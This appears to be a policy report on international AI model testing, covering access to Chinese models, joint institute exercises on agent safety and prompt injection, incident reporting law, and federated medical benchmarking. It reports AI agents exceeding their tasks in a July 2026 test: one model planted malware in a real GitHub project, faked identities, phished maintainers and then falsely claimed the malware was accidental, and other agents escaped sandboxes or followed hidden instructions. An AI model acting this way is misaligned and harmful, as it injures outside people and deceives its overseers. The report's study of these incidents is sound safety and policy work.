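A downloaded copy of a Chinese model may behave differently from the hosted service that most people use. The company can add filters, hidden instructions and search tools to the hosted version and change them at any time. Evaluators can study these only by querying the service, which may mean sending their questions to machines in China. An institute could reasonably do this with public questions, but with a private test such as PortBench, it would risk revealing the questions to the developer.

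Timing is another limitation. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were due. They wrote that they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

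Even this limited test was useful. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, which the strongest models achieved in about half the tasks. If the result had been more alarming, there would still have been a few days to warn Moonshot before it published the weights.

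Downloading weights also reveals nothing about models that a company keeps to itself. A Chinese developer might use a stronger model internally for months, to write code or do research, before releasing it. Some Chinese models never become open. Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. If the leading Chinese companies did this with all their best models, CAISI would lose its main way of testing them and would depend on hosted access, which the developer or the Chinese government could cut off.

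### What Chinese evaluators can test

Chinese evaluators already have this problem with American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused service to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. A Chinese institute that used a foreign account to get around these rules would breach the developer's terms and could lose access mid-test. It also could not get the access AISI gets, such as to a version of the model without safeguards.

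The companies have commercial and security reasons for these restrictions. A long series of test questions from China can look like an attempt to train a rival model on the answers. Another US Commerce Department order like the one of June 2026 could add a legal barrier.

Chinese evaluators can download American open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, and test them as thoroughly as CAISI tests DeepSeek's. But the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese officials have to rely mostly on system cards and on evaluations by American and British institutes to learn what those models can do. They may trust CAISI's account of an American model as little as Washington would trust a Chinese institute's account of DeepSeek.

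An official joint test would be one solution. The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the China AI Safety and Development Association has been China's counterpart to the foreign institutes since 2025. However, China has not joined the institutes' international network, and NIST's list of CAISI's work includes joint tests with Britain but none with a Chinese body.

The data laws would not prevent a modest first attempt at joint testing. The two sides could agree on a set of invented questions, each run them on its own country's models, and exchange the scores. No personal data or weights would cross the border. Each side would have to trust the other to report its scores honestly, although the Americans could already check the scores of China's open-weight models by running the questions themselves.

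## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has not joined. The network has published three joint tests since it was founded in November 2024. In each one, institutes on several continents tested the same models and compared their results. The institutes mostly avoided legal barriers by choosing material that few laws restrict, but this also limited what they could learn from the tests.

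The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now present their work as measurement science, but politics still affects it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says one aim of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence", so China is unlikely to join soon.

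### The first two exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the scores they recorded on the same public set of school maths problems differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

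The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Members translated over 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, and each institute judged the replies in languages its staff knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

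Britain ran a cybersecurity benchmark that France had developed for internal use, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Two governments that trust each other can therefore share private test questions across borders.

### Leakage and fraud in nine languages

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The network published the first results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report followed in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant. The United States did attend the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department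 of Industry, Science and Resources, and the cybersecurity tests used code that CAISI had written.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks of three kinds. The institutes took most of the tasks from seven public benchmarks and adapted them for agents. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, some about M-Pesa, a mobile payment service.

| Task | Example | How the agent passes |
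|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The user asks for someone else's chat history | It refuses |
| Harmless request with a hidden instruction | A file the agent reads tells it to send the user's money to a stranger | It ignores or refuses the hidden instruction |
| Harmless request that is easy to handle unsafely | The user asks the agent to post some tweets, one of which contains a password | It leaves out the password or asks what to do |

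The agents could choose from 132 synthetic tools. A synthetic payment tool, for example, returns a confirmation but moves no money. Members translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

Singapore ran two agents, a larger closed-weight one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models then judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators judged it separately. The report does not name any of the models. The averages for the judges come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

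| Measure | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's pass rate | 33–57% | 46% |
| Model B's pass rate | 14–35% | 23% |
| Closed-weight judge's disagreement with humans | 15–36% | 23% |
| Open-weight judge's disagreement with humans | 23–41% | 28% |

The pass rates are low, but they measure ability as well as safety. An agent that could not use its tools failed a harmless task even if it did nothing dangerous, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for this reason. Weak ability could also make an agent look safe. Model B did better on the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian annotators suspected that this was because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

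The Telugu tests gave clearer evidence of weak safeguards. Both agents refused an English request to pose as phone company staff and direct a customer to a fake PIN-change page, but carried out the same request in Telugu. Model A's overall pass rate was about 25 percentage points lower in Telugu than in English. With 156 tasks and one run per language, each pass rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the 25-point gap is probably real, but many of the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance.

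The automated judges were usually too lenient. Some agents started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question, which the humans counted as a failure but some judges counted as a pass. A reliable automated judge could grade transcripts wherever they were already stored, without anyone sending them across borders. Because the judges and humans disagreed on about a quarter of tasks, the institutes still needed native speakers and had to send them the transcripts.

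### Changing one setting at a time

Britain led the cybersecurity tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The three institutes tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on 119 hacking challenges from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. All three started from the same baseline, with ten attempts per task, and each then changed different settings.

| Setting | Baseline | Variation | Effect on success |
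|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | 0.7 | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values |
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million | Almost none |
| Instructions to the agent | Standard prompt | Two prompts that encouraged more reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Bash and Python, two ways of running commands | One of them removed | No significant effect |

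The benchmark affected the results most. Under the standard prompt, Model E solved about two thirds of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of the harder Cybench tasks.

The temperature result shows how an unnoticed setting can spoil a comparison. Model F's configuration had two additional limits on randomness, which may be why a higher temperature hardly affected it. Two institutes could both report a temperature of 1.0 and still test under different conditions. Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F in their closing summary but repeatedly attribute it to Model E in their detailed analysis, so they probably swapped the labels in the summary.

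Faults in the test environment also affected scores. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models might have worked around many of these faults, but an institute whose environment had fewer of them could have reported a higher score for the same model.

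### What the design avoided and what it gave up

The members could send the questions to one another freely because most were already public and the people in them were invented. If the tasks had contained French customers' real bank records, France would have needed a lawful way under the GDPR to send them to Singapore. The synthetic tools also kept agents from harming real people, as they did in AISI's accident a year later.

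The cybersecurity tests used open-weight models, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. In the main leakage and fraud tests, only Singapore had to run the closed-weight Model A, although South Korea also used it in an additional experiment. Canadian staff handled Farsi and Telugu, so the network did not need partners or data from Iran or India.

However, relying on public questions leaves the scores open to contamination. Singapore has tried one way to keep questions secret, using a secure enclave.

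The exercise also left out the most dangerous capabilities. It had no biology tests, and the cybersecurity tasks were public training puzzles. Members test more dangerous capabilities together in smaller groups, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. A transcript of a model writing a working attack on real software would be much harder to send to nine institutes, and US export controls might apply to it.

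Avoiding real data and tools made the tasks less realistic. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept the site's ordinary search commands. In at least seven of the English runs, the agent seemed to realise it was in a simulation. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. It is hard to know whether that agent would have done the same for a real criminal.

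Because one institute ran the tests, the others depended on it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined each member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating replies to designing tasks, but the paper found no record of Kenya running a model. This doesn't prove that Kenya lacked the ability, but a country that only translates and annotates cannot easily check the central result, or repeat the test if the lead institute loses interest.

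### Comparing results when the data cannot travel

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its members' first shared guidance. It advises evaluators to always score answers with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and other settings may differ between models if the aim is to measure the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Prompting had affected scores in the first exercise, where the Americans spent extra time improving their prompt for a reading test and scored 82.7, while the British used basic instructions and scored 73.3.

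The document also asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record:

- the model's version and the company that hosted it;
- the exact version of the test code;
- the prompts and the settings for randomness and reasoning effort;
- whether safeguards were on.

The host matters because companies can run the same weights differently. For example, some store them less precisely to save money, which can make the model less capable.

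Logs are the hardest of these records to share, since they contain the questions and replies. In 2024 the three institutes found the cause of their different maths scores by reading one another's logs. If the questions had contained patient records, the institutes could have exchanged code and settings but probably not the logs.

One solution would be for two institutes to rehearse on a public test, running the same code and comparing every answer until their scores agreed. Each could then run its own private questions locally and send only the scores and settings. A rehearsal would have caught Singapore's problem with the maths test, but it could miss a fault that appears only with the private data, such as a medical record too long for the model to read in full.

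Scores from different private tests are not directly comparable, because one test may be harder. The institutes could deal with this by also testing an older open-weight model that they all can download. Suppose the older model scores 60% and a new one 75% in Seoul, while in Paris they score 40% and 57%. The raw scores differ, but in both cities the new model's odds of success are about twice the older one's.

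*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI Safety Institute and published by the country's industry department (ISED), proposes rules for deciding what to disclose. It recommends that evaluators be open by default but withhold dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards, and a large proportion of their test questions. They should still explain how they built and checked a secret dataset, and might add invented examples.

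How much to share would depend on the recipient. The public would get enough to understand a result, developers might get details of the flaws they need to fix, and trusted bodies, including the network's members, could receive sensitive findings under suitable controls. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposes a similar division for biology tests. These proposals deal with secrecy, not data protection law, which may forbid an institute to send patients' records even to a foreign partner it trusts completely.

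### Whether one institute could accept another's results

Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's test results instead of repeating the test. Fewer institutes would need to test a model in the short period before its release, and private questions could stay in the country where they were written. The network has not announced such a scheme. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* promised something similar, saying that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. But Scale AI was describing its own service, and sharing a result does not oblige anyone to accept it.

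The first joint exercise is a good reason not to give up repeated tests entirely. If the other institutes had accepted Singapore's original score of 89.9%, they might never have found the problem. A partial check would take much less work than a full repeat. Singapore's corrected score was 6.3 points higher, so a second institute that repeated 100 randomly chosen questions would, on average, have found about six more correct answers than Singapore first reported. It could have spotted the problem quickly by comparing the two sets of answers one by one.

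The members' shared guidance is also too narrow to support recognition of the most important tests. It does not cover agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. Participants at the December 2025 meeting in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a standard report should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

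Secrecy is a more serious problem. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. American policy then moved towards withholding more. In June 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI published assessments of Chinese models from July, so the halt either was short or did not cover all its work.

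President Trump's executive order of 2 June also called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. A close ally might see the details under a separate security agreement, but the whole network probably would not. Members that could not examine the scoring rules or logs would have to take an American result on trust.

Recognizing another institute's results is most realistic for tests of general ability that several institutes have agreed on in advance, with a small sample repeated as a check. It would work less well for tests of safeguards, since an agent that refuses a request in English to commit fraud may agree to the same request in Telugu. Governments would still want their own tests of threats to their infrastructure.

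## Reporting an AI incident across borders

In late July 2026, AI agents under test at Britain's AISI took unauthorised action against real people on the open internet. The test ran on British government machines, but the models came from two American companies, and the agents' main target was a software project on GitHub, an American platform. The institute's staff, the two companies and the people targeted therefore each knew part of what had happened. Whether foreign governments heard about it depended mostly on what AISI and the companies chose to publish.

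### The July 2026 incident

To compare an old and a new simulated network, AISI had seven models try to break into them in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

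In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the route that Mythos 5 was meant to use. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that, after permitted methods failed, the model found that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub. It tried to plant malware in a GitHub project belonging to unrelated developers so that the machine would download it. It opened an account through the anonymity network Tor, submitted the malicious code and emailed the project's maintainers, pretending to be human. It then invented a second person to vouch for the code.

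A member of the public tested other code from the agent in isolation and warned the maintainers. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent responded by rewriting its code history and claiming that it had included the malware by accident. A maintainer refused the code, and the agent was still pressing for approval when it ran out of tokens. Agents in other runs found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

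AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and accepted that its set-up had partly enabled the behaviour, since nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain this, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

### Who knew, and who had the evidence

AISI's security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities that day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic knew by 4 August, since Axios' *Safety testers find more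 examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a company statement from that day. When The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had told the police about possible computer misuse offences, it got no immediate answer.

This was quick compared with the summer's other incidents, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares. OpenAI's agents spent about four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Anthropic took until July to find three break-ins by its models, the earliest from April, and the organisations affected had not noticed them. It later found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have brought any of Anthropic's four incidents to light sooner.

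AISI had the fullest record of what the agents did because it ran the test software. The 122 runs produced more than 212,000 messages. However, AISI saw only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller Anthropic model, and warned that these might be less faithful than the original. At one point the smaller model stopped mid-summary and refused to assist with social engineering.

Anthropic had the model and its training records, but on 9 September it had not yet assessed AISI's transcripts. It published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, 87 days after AISI detected the incident. The paper examines one transcript in depth and also covers the other eight in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. Anthropic was investigating four incidents of its own during that time, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone withheld the transcripts.

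The transcripts let Anthropic replay the incident without real internet access. When Anthropic restarted the model from early points in the transcripts, the model began the attack in 83% of replays. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time.

AISI published its own investigation the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It found that in simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Anthropic reported that newer models began the attack in at most 13% of replays. AISI pointed out that these models also mentioned being in a test more often, so the improvement might not carry over to real situations.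 A government with only Anthropic's account could easily have been too reassured.

### Who would have to be told

The main reporting laws require a model's developer or the operator of the attacked system to report an incident. None of the regimes in the table requires an outside tester to report, even though AISI was the first to know about this incident.

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline |
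|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Developer | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay; the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
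| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | The same definition as California's | An office in the state's financial services department, within 72 hours |
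| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Operator of the affected network in China | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of over 1 million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan | The provincial cyberspace office, within 4 hours; critical infrastructure operators tell their regulator and the police within 1 hour |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Critical infrastructure operator | A substantial cyber incident | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, once CISA's rule under the act applies |

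The July incident probably did not meet any of these definitions. California's definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that even the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions. The AISI incident is less likely to qualify because Mythos 5 deceived a GitHub maintainer, not Anthropic.

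The EU definition also depends on harm. If the maintainer lived in the EU, someone might argue that the agent's research into that person broke data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But it's unclear whether Mythos 5, which Anthropic was offering only to selected partners, was on the EU market.

The duties would have applied if the attack had succeeded and done enough damage. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code, and the malware had then shut down hospital systems in several countries and led to a patient's death in France. Anthropic would have had 10 days to report the death to the AI Office under the code of practice, which it has signed, and probably 15 days to report to California. A Chinese hospital with losses above 5 million yuan would have had at most four hours to report, and an American hospital covered by CISA's rule would have had 72 hours. Each hospital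 would have reported to an authority in its own jurisdiction. None of the five regimes would have required AISI to report.

The US federal law covers operators such as hospitals and power companies, and was not written for AI developers. The closest Anthropic came to having a federal duty was its 30 June promise to report malicious activity to the government, made in return for the end of the export order. That promise may cover only malicious users. If it also covers a model that acts maliciously during a foreign government's test, Washington was entitled to a report, but Brussels and Tokyo were not.

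Contracts could fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, lists practices that the company asks outside testers to follow when they run its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. These include sealed test environments, clear limits in every prompt and monitoring that ends a run when the model exceeds those limits. The list sets no deadline for telling Anthropic, other testers or a government about an incident. Adding one would take little effort and would bind testers in any country.

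### What keeps a report at home

Logs of an incident like this one contain personal data. Mythos 5 had researched the maintainers and written to them, so their names and addresses would appear in the transcripts. British law restricts sending such data abroad, much as the GDPR does. Whoever sends the logs abroad therefore has to remove the personal data or find a lawful way to transfer it.

Removing personal data from the transcripts is manageable if the sender selects only the relevant runs. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 590 hours to check all 212,000 messages. If the ten runs with unauthorised actions were of average length, they would contain about 17,000 messages and take about 48 hours to check. Data protection law did not stop transcripts from being sent abroad. Anthropic analysed nine of them, and by October AISI was also sharing transcripts with METR, an American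 non-profit that was preparing an independent review.

Trade secrets are harder to remove because they may be the most useful part of the evidence. AISI suspected that Mythos 5 had engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. To confirm this, AISI would need information about the model's training, which it does not have. METR had a similar problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers.

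A report may also describe an unfixed security flaw. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, and a detailed account would have helped attackers until a fix was available. The usual solution is to tell the software's supplier first and everyone else later. In China, the ban on sharing unpublished vulnerabilities abroad would also apply. Passwords that still work pose a similar danger, as the case of the agents that reused accounts on GitHub showed.

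Some details may be classified. A report might reveal what a government knows about an enemy's methods or about weaknesses in its own infrastructure, in which case the government could share it only with close allies.

Even after an incident report reaches one government, it may not reach others. SB 53 lets California's officials pass reports to the governor, the state legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but its list does not include foreign governments. The EU's AI Act allows wider sharing. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states can exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. But AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so the bodies best able to understand a report might not be entitled to receive it.

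### A report without the logs

An evaluator can leave out everything described above and still tell a foreign institute a good deal:

- the dates, the model and version, and who ran the test;
- whether safeguards and internet access were on, and what limits the prompt set;
- how many runs went wrong, and what kinds of unauthorised action the agents took;
- what kind of people or systems the agents targeted, and any known harm;
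- how staff detected the incident and how long they took to stop it;
- what the evaluator has changed since.

AISI's public account of 4 August contains nearly all of this. Another institute could have used it that day to check whether its own agents had open internet access and to start searching old transcripts for similar behaviour, as AISI did with about 40,000 earlier samples.

However, a summary depends on its author's understanding, which may be wrong early in an investigation. On 30 July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had behaved recklessly. An institute that relied on the first report might have fixed its network settings and looked no further. A short early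 report therefore needs a fuller follow-up.

The fuller report can include a reconstruction in place of the original logs. Järviniemi and colleagues built simulated versions of the test, and these can use invented maintainers and a fictional software project. An institute could send such a simulation abroad without exposing anyone's personal data, and a foreign colleague with access to the model could rerun the experiment. The results would be less certain than evidence from the real event, especially if the model recognises the simulation.

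Publishing a complete log is sometimes possible too. Anthropic notified everyone affected by another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and then released the transcript.

### The OECD framework and the example of aviation

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory, cover matters such as the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system's task. The criteria do not call for raw logs, so an institute could complete a report despite most of the obstacles above.

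A common format would help, because public accounts of the same incident can differ. The AI Incident Database dates the AISI incident to 26 July, while AISI's account spreads the events over four days. The database also lists software developers and GitHub users among those allegedly harmed, while AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Both descriptions are defensible, because a person who receives deceptive messages from a machine has arguably been harmed. But the OECD's definitions use harm to distinguish an "incident" from a "hazard", so two governments could easily count the same event differently.

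The framework's main weakness is that it is voluntary. It specifies what a report should contain but sets no deadline, and it doesn't require anyone to write a report or require the government that receives one to warn others.

Countries have had to report aviation accidents to each other for decades. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, a country where an accident happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country, even if its information is incomplete. Those countries can send representatives, who get access to the evidence but may not publish it without the investigating country's consent. The wreckage can stay where it is. The investigation's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the rules limit the use of cockpit recordings for other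 purposes.

If AI had the same system, Britain would have had to notify the US government promptly after 28 July, and American investigators could have read the full logs in London. The rule on blame would also help. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the evidence in such cases is spread among parties with different interests in how it is interpreted, and a developer that fears a lawsuit has good reason to say little. But aviation has advantages that AI lacks. A crash is hard to hide, and manufacturers don't usually think a rival could copy a wing design from an accident report and use it within months.

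Arnold and Llerena make a more modest proposal, that the United States and its close allies share selected information about AI security incidents under the confidentiality agreements that Article 78(5) allows. They also favour a simple notice while an incident is under way and a thorough report afterwards, similar to the practice in aviation. Because their plan deals with reports that governments already hold, it would add little unless governments also widened the definitions that determine what developers must report, as Arnold and Llerena recommend.

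### Localization or the missing duty

The lack of a duty to share was the larger obstacle in the July case, and probably is in most others. Transcripts reached American analysts despite the personal data in them, and a useful summary needed no personal data. But no regime in the table required AISI to report the incident, and the developers probably had no duty to either. Foreign institutes learned about it because AISI decided to publish. An evaluator with less confidence in its procedures, or more fear of losing access to the next model, might not have published. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI a few weeks later, though nobody has shown that the report was the reason.

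Localization would matter more if investigators needed the raw logs and these contained, for example, thousands of patients' conversations with a medical chatbot. In China, it could block even a summary of the incident, because the Data Security Law bans giving any data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer whose agent had attacked a German company might therefore need the Chinese government's permission before answering questions from the German police.

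## Federated testing of medical AI with MedPerf

If patient records can't leave a hospital, testers can send the model to the hospital. In federated testing, each hospital runs the model on its own patients' data and returns only the scores. Testers have used MedPerf, an open-source platform from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, to do this with hospitals on six continents.

### From the task to the scores

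*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how a test works. The programs are sent in containers, which hold everything a program needs to run on different computers.

1. A benchmark committee, which might include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives, defines the task. It decides which patients to include, how experts should label the data and how to score the models. It also supplies containers that prepare the data and calculate the scores, plus an example model. A MedPerf administrator must approve the benchmark.
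2. Each hospital runs the preparation container on its own records, which puts them in a common format and checks them for faults. The hospital then registers the dataset with the MedPerf server. It may send summary statistics, but it sends no patient records.
3. The developer packages its model in a container and uploads it to an online registry. If the model passes a compatibility test, the committee can add it to the benchmark.
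4. The hospital downloads the model, checks that it is safe and approves the run. The scoring container compares the model's predictions with the hospital's labels.
5. Hospital staff review the scores and decide whether to upload them.

The model doesn't need a network connection while it runs, so a hospital can disconnect the machine to stop a malicious container from sending records out. A container could still hide patient data in its results file, which is a good reason for staff to check the file before uploading it.

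MedPerf can also save legal work. Hospitals normally need an agreement before they share data, and negotiating one often takes several months. MedPerf's standard terms, which include a ban on reverse engineering the models, can replace much of that negotiation.

Differences between hospitals' records are harder to standardise. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents another federated platform, rates MedPerf's support for this as only partial because each benchmark has its own preparation program and MedPerf lacks a complete system for translating between hospitals' formats and terms.

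### The pilot studies

Karargyris and colleagues tried MedPerf in four pilots.

| Task | Data |
|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours in MRI scans | Public |
| Outlining the pancreas in CT scans | Public |
| Recognising the stage of an operation from video | Private |
| Reading chest X-rays, with the test running in the cloud | Public |

Dana-Farber's *Bridging the gap between medical AI research and real world clinical impact* lists the teams behind the pilots and a larger brain tumour study: the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, the University of Pennsylvania, IHU Strasbourg in France, and the technology companies Intel and Nutanix. The pilots mainly tested the software. In the brain tumour and pancreas pilots, each "data owner" represented one public dataset, so there was no private data to protect. Users liked the platform's versatility but complained about thin documentation and uninformative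 error messages.

### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The larger study, the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, was a much harder test. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report that it used MedPerf to evaluate 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions. The data came from 17 countries. Each model had to outline three regions of a tumour, and the Dice score measured how well its outline *P* overlapped with the expert's outline *E*:

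Dice = 2 × |*P* ∩ *E*| / (|*P*| + |*E*|).

A score of 1 means the outlines match perfectly, and 0 means they don't overlap at all. Human experts who outline the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other.

At most institutions, the top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9. But the models did noticeably worse at several institutions, and even the best model failed badly on some patients. These failures also occurred at hospitals that had contributed other patients to the training data, so unfamiliar scanners or populations can't be the whole explanation. The organisers had trouble finding other causes because privacy rules often kept them from seeing the images or patient details.

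Errors in the hospitals' own labels were another problem. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share scans from 1,201 patients, and an organiser found major errors in the expert outlines for 125 of them, or 10.4%. Removing these cases hardly changed the results, but nobody could check the other 16 institutions in the same way. Hospitals could find many of these errors themselves by first reviewing the cases on which a leading model scored lowest. The lowest-scoring fifth of cases contained 54% of the major errors.

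Installing the software at every site took several weeks, and technical faults kept five institutions from running all the models. The computing was faster, since a single graphics processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours. An existing network can therefore test a new model quickly, but setting up a new one would probably take longer than the few days that developers sometimes allow for testing before release.

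A follow-up study, FeTS 2.0, had 51 participating institutions by August 2024, according to MLCommons. Inconsistent labels remained a problem because each institution normally used its own expert. MLCommons was exploring a remedy in which a central group of experts would label scans remotely. Under the GDPR, viewing European scans from abroad would count as a transfer.

### How a pooled score can hide a bad result

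Suppose three hospitals test a model that detects tumours, and each reports its number of patients and the model's error rate.

| Hospital | Patients | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| B | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| C | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

The overall rate weights each hospital's rate *p* by its number of patients *n*:

(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) = (32 + 9 + 15) / 1,000 = 5.6%.

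An evaluator with all 1,000 records in one place would have calculated the same figure. Some other measures are harder to combine across sites. For example, an evaluator can't calculate the median score of all the patients from three local medians.

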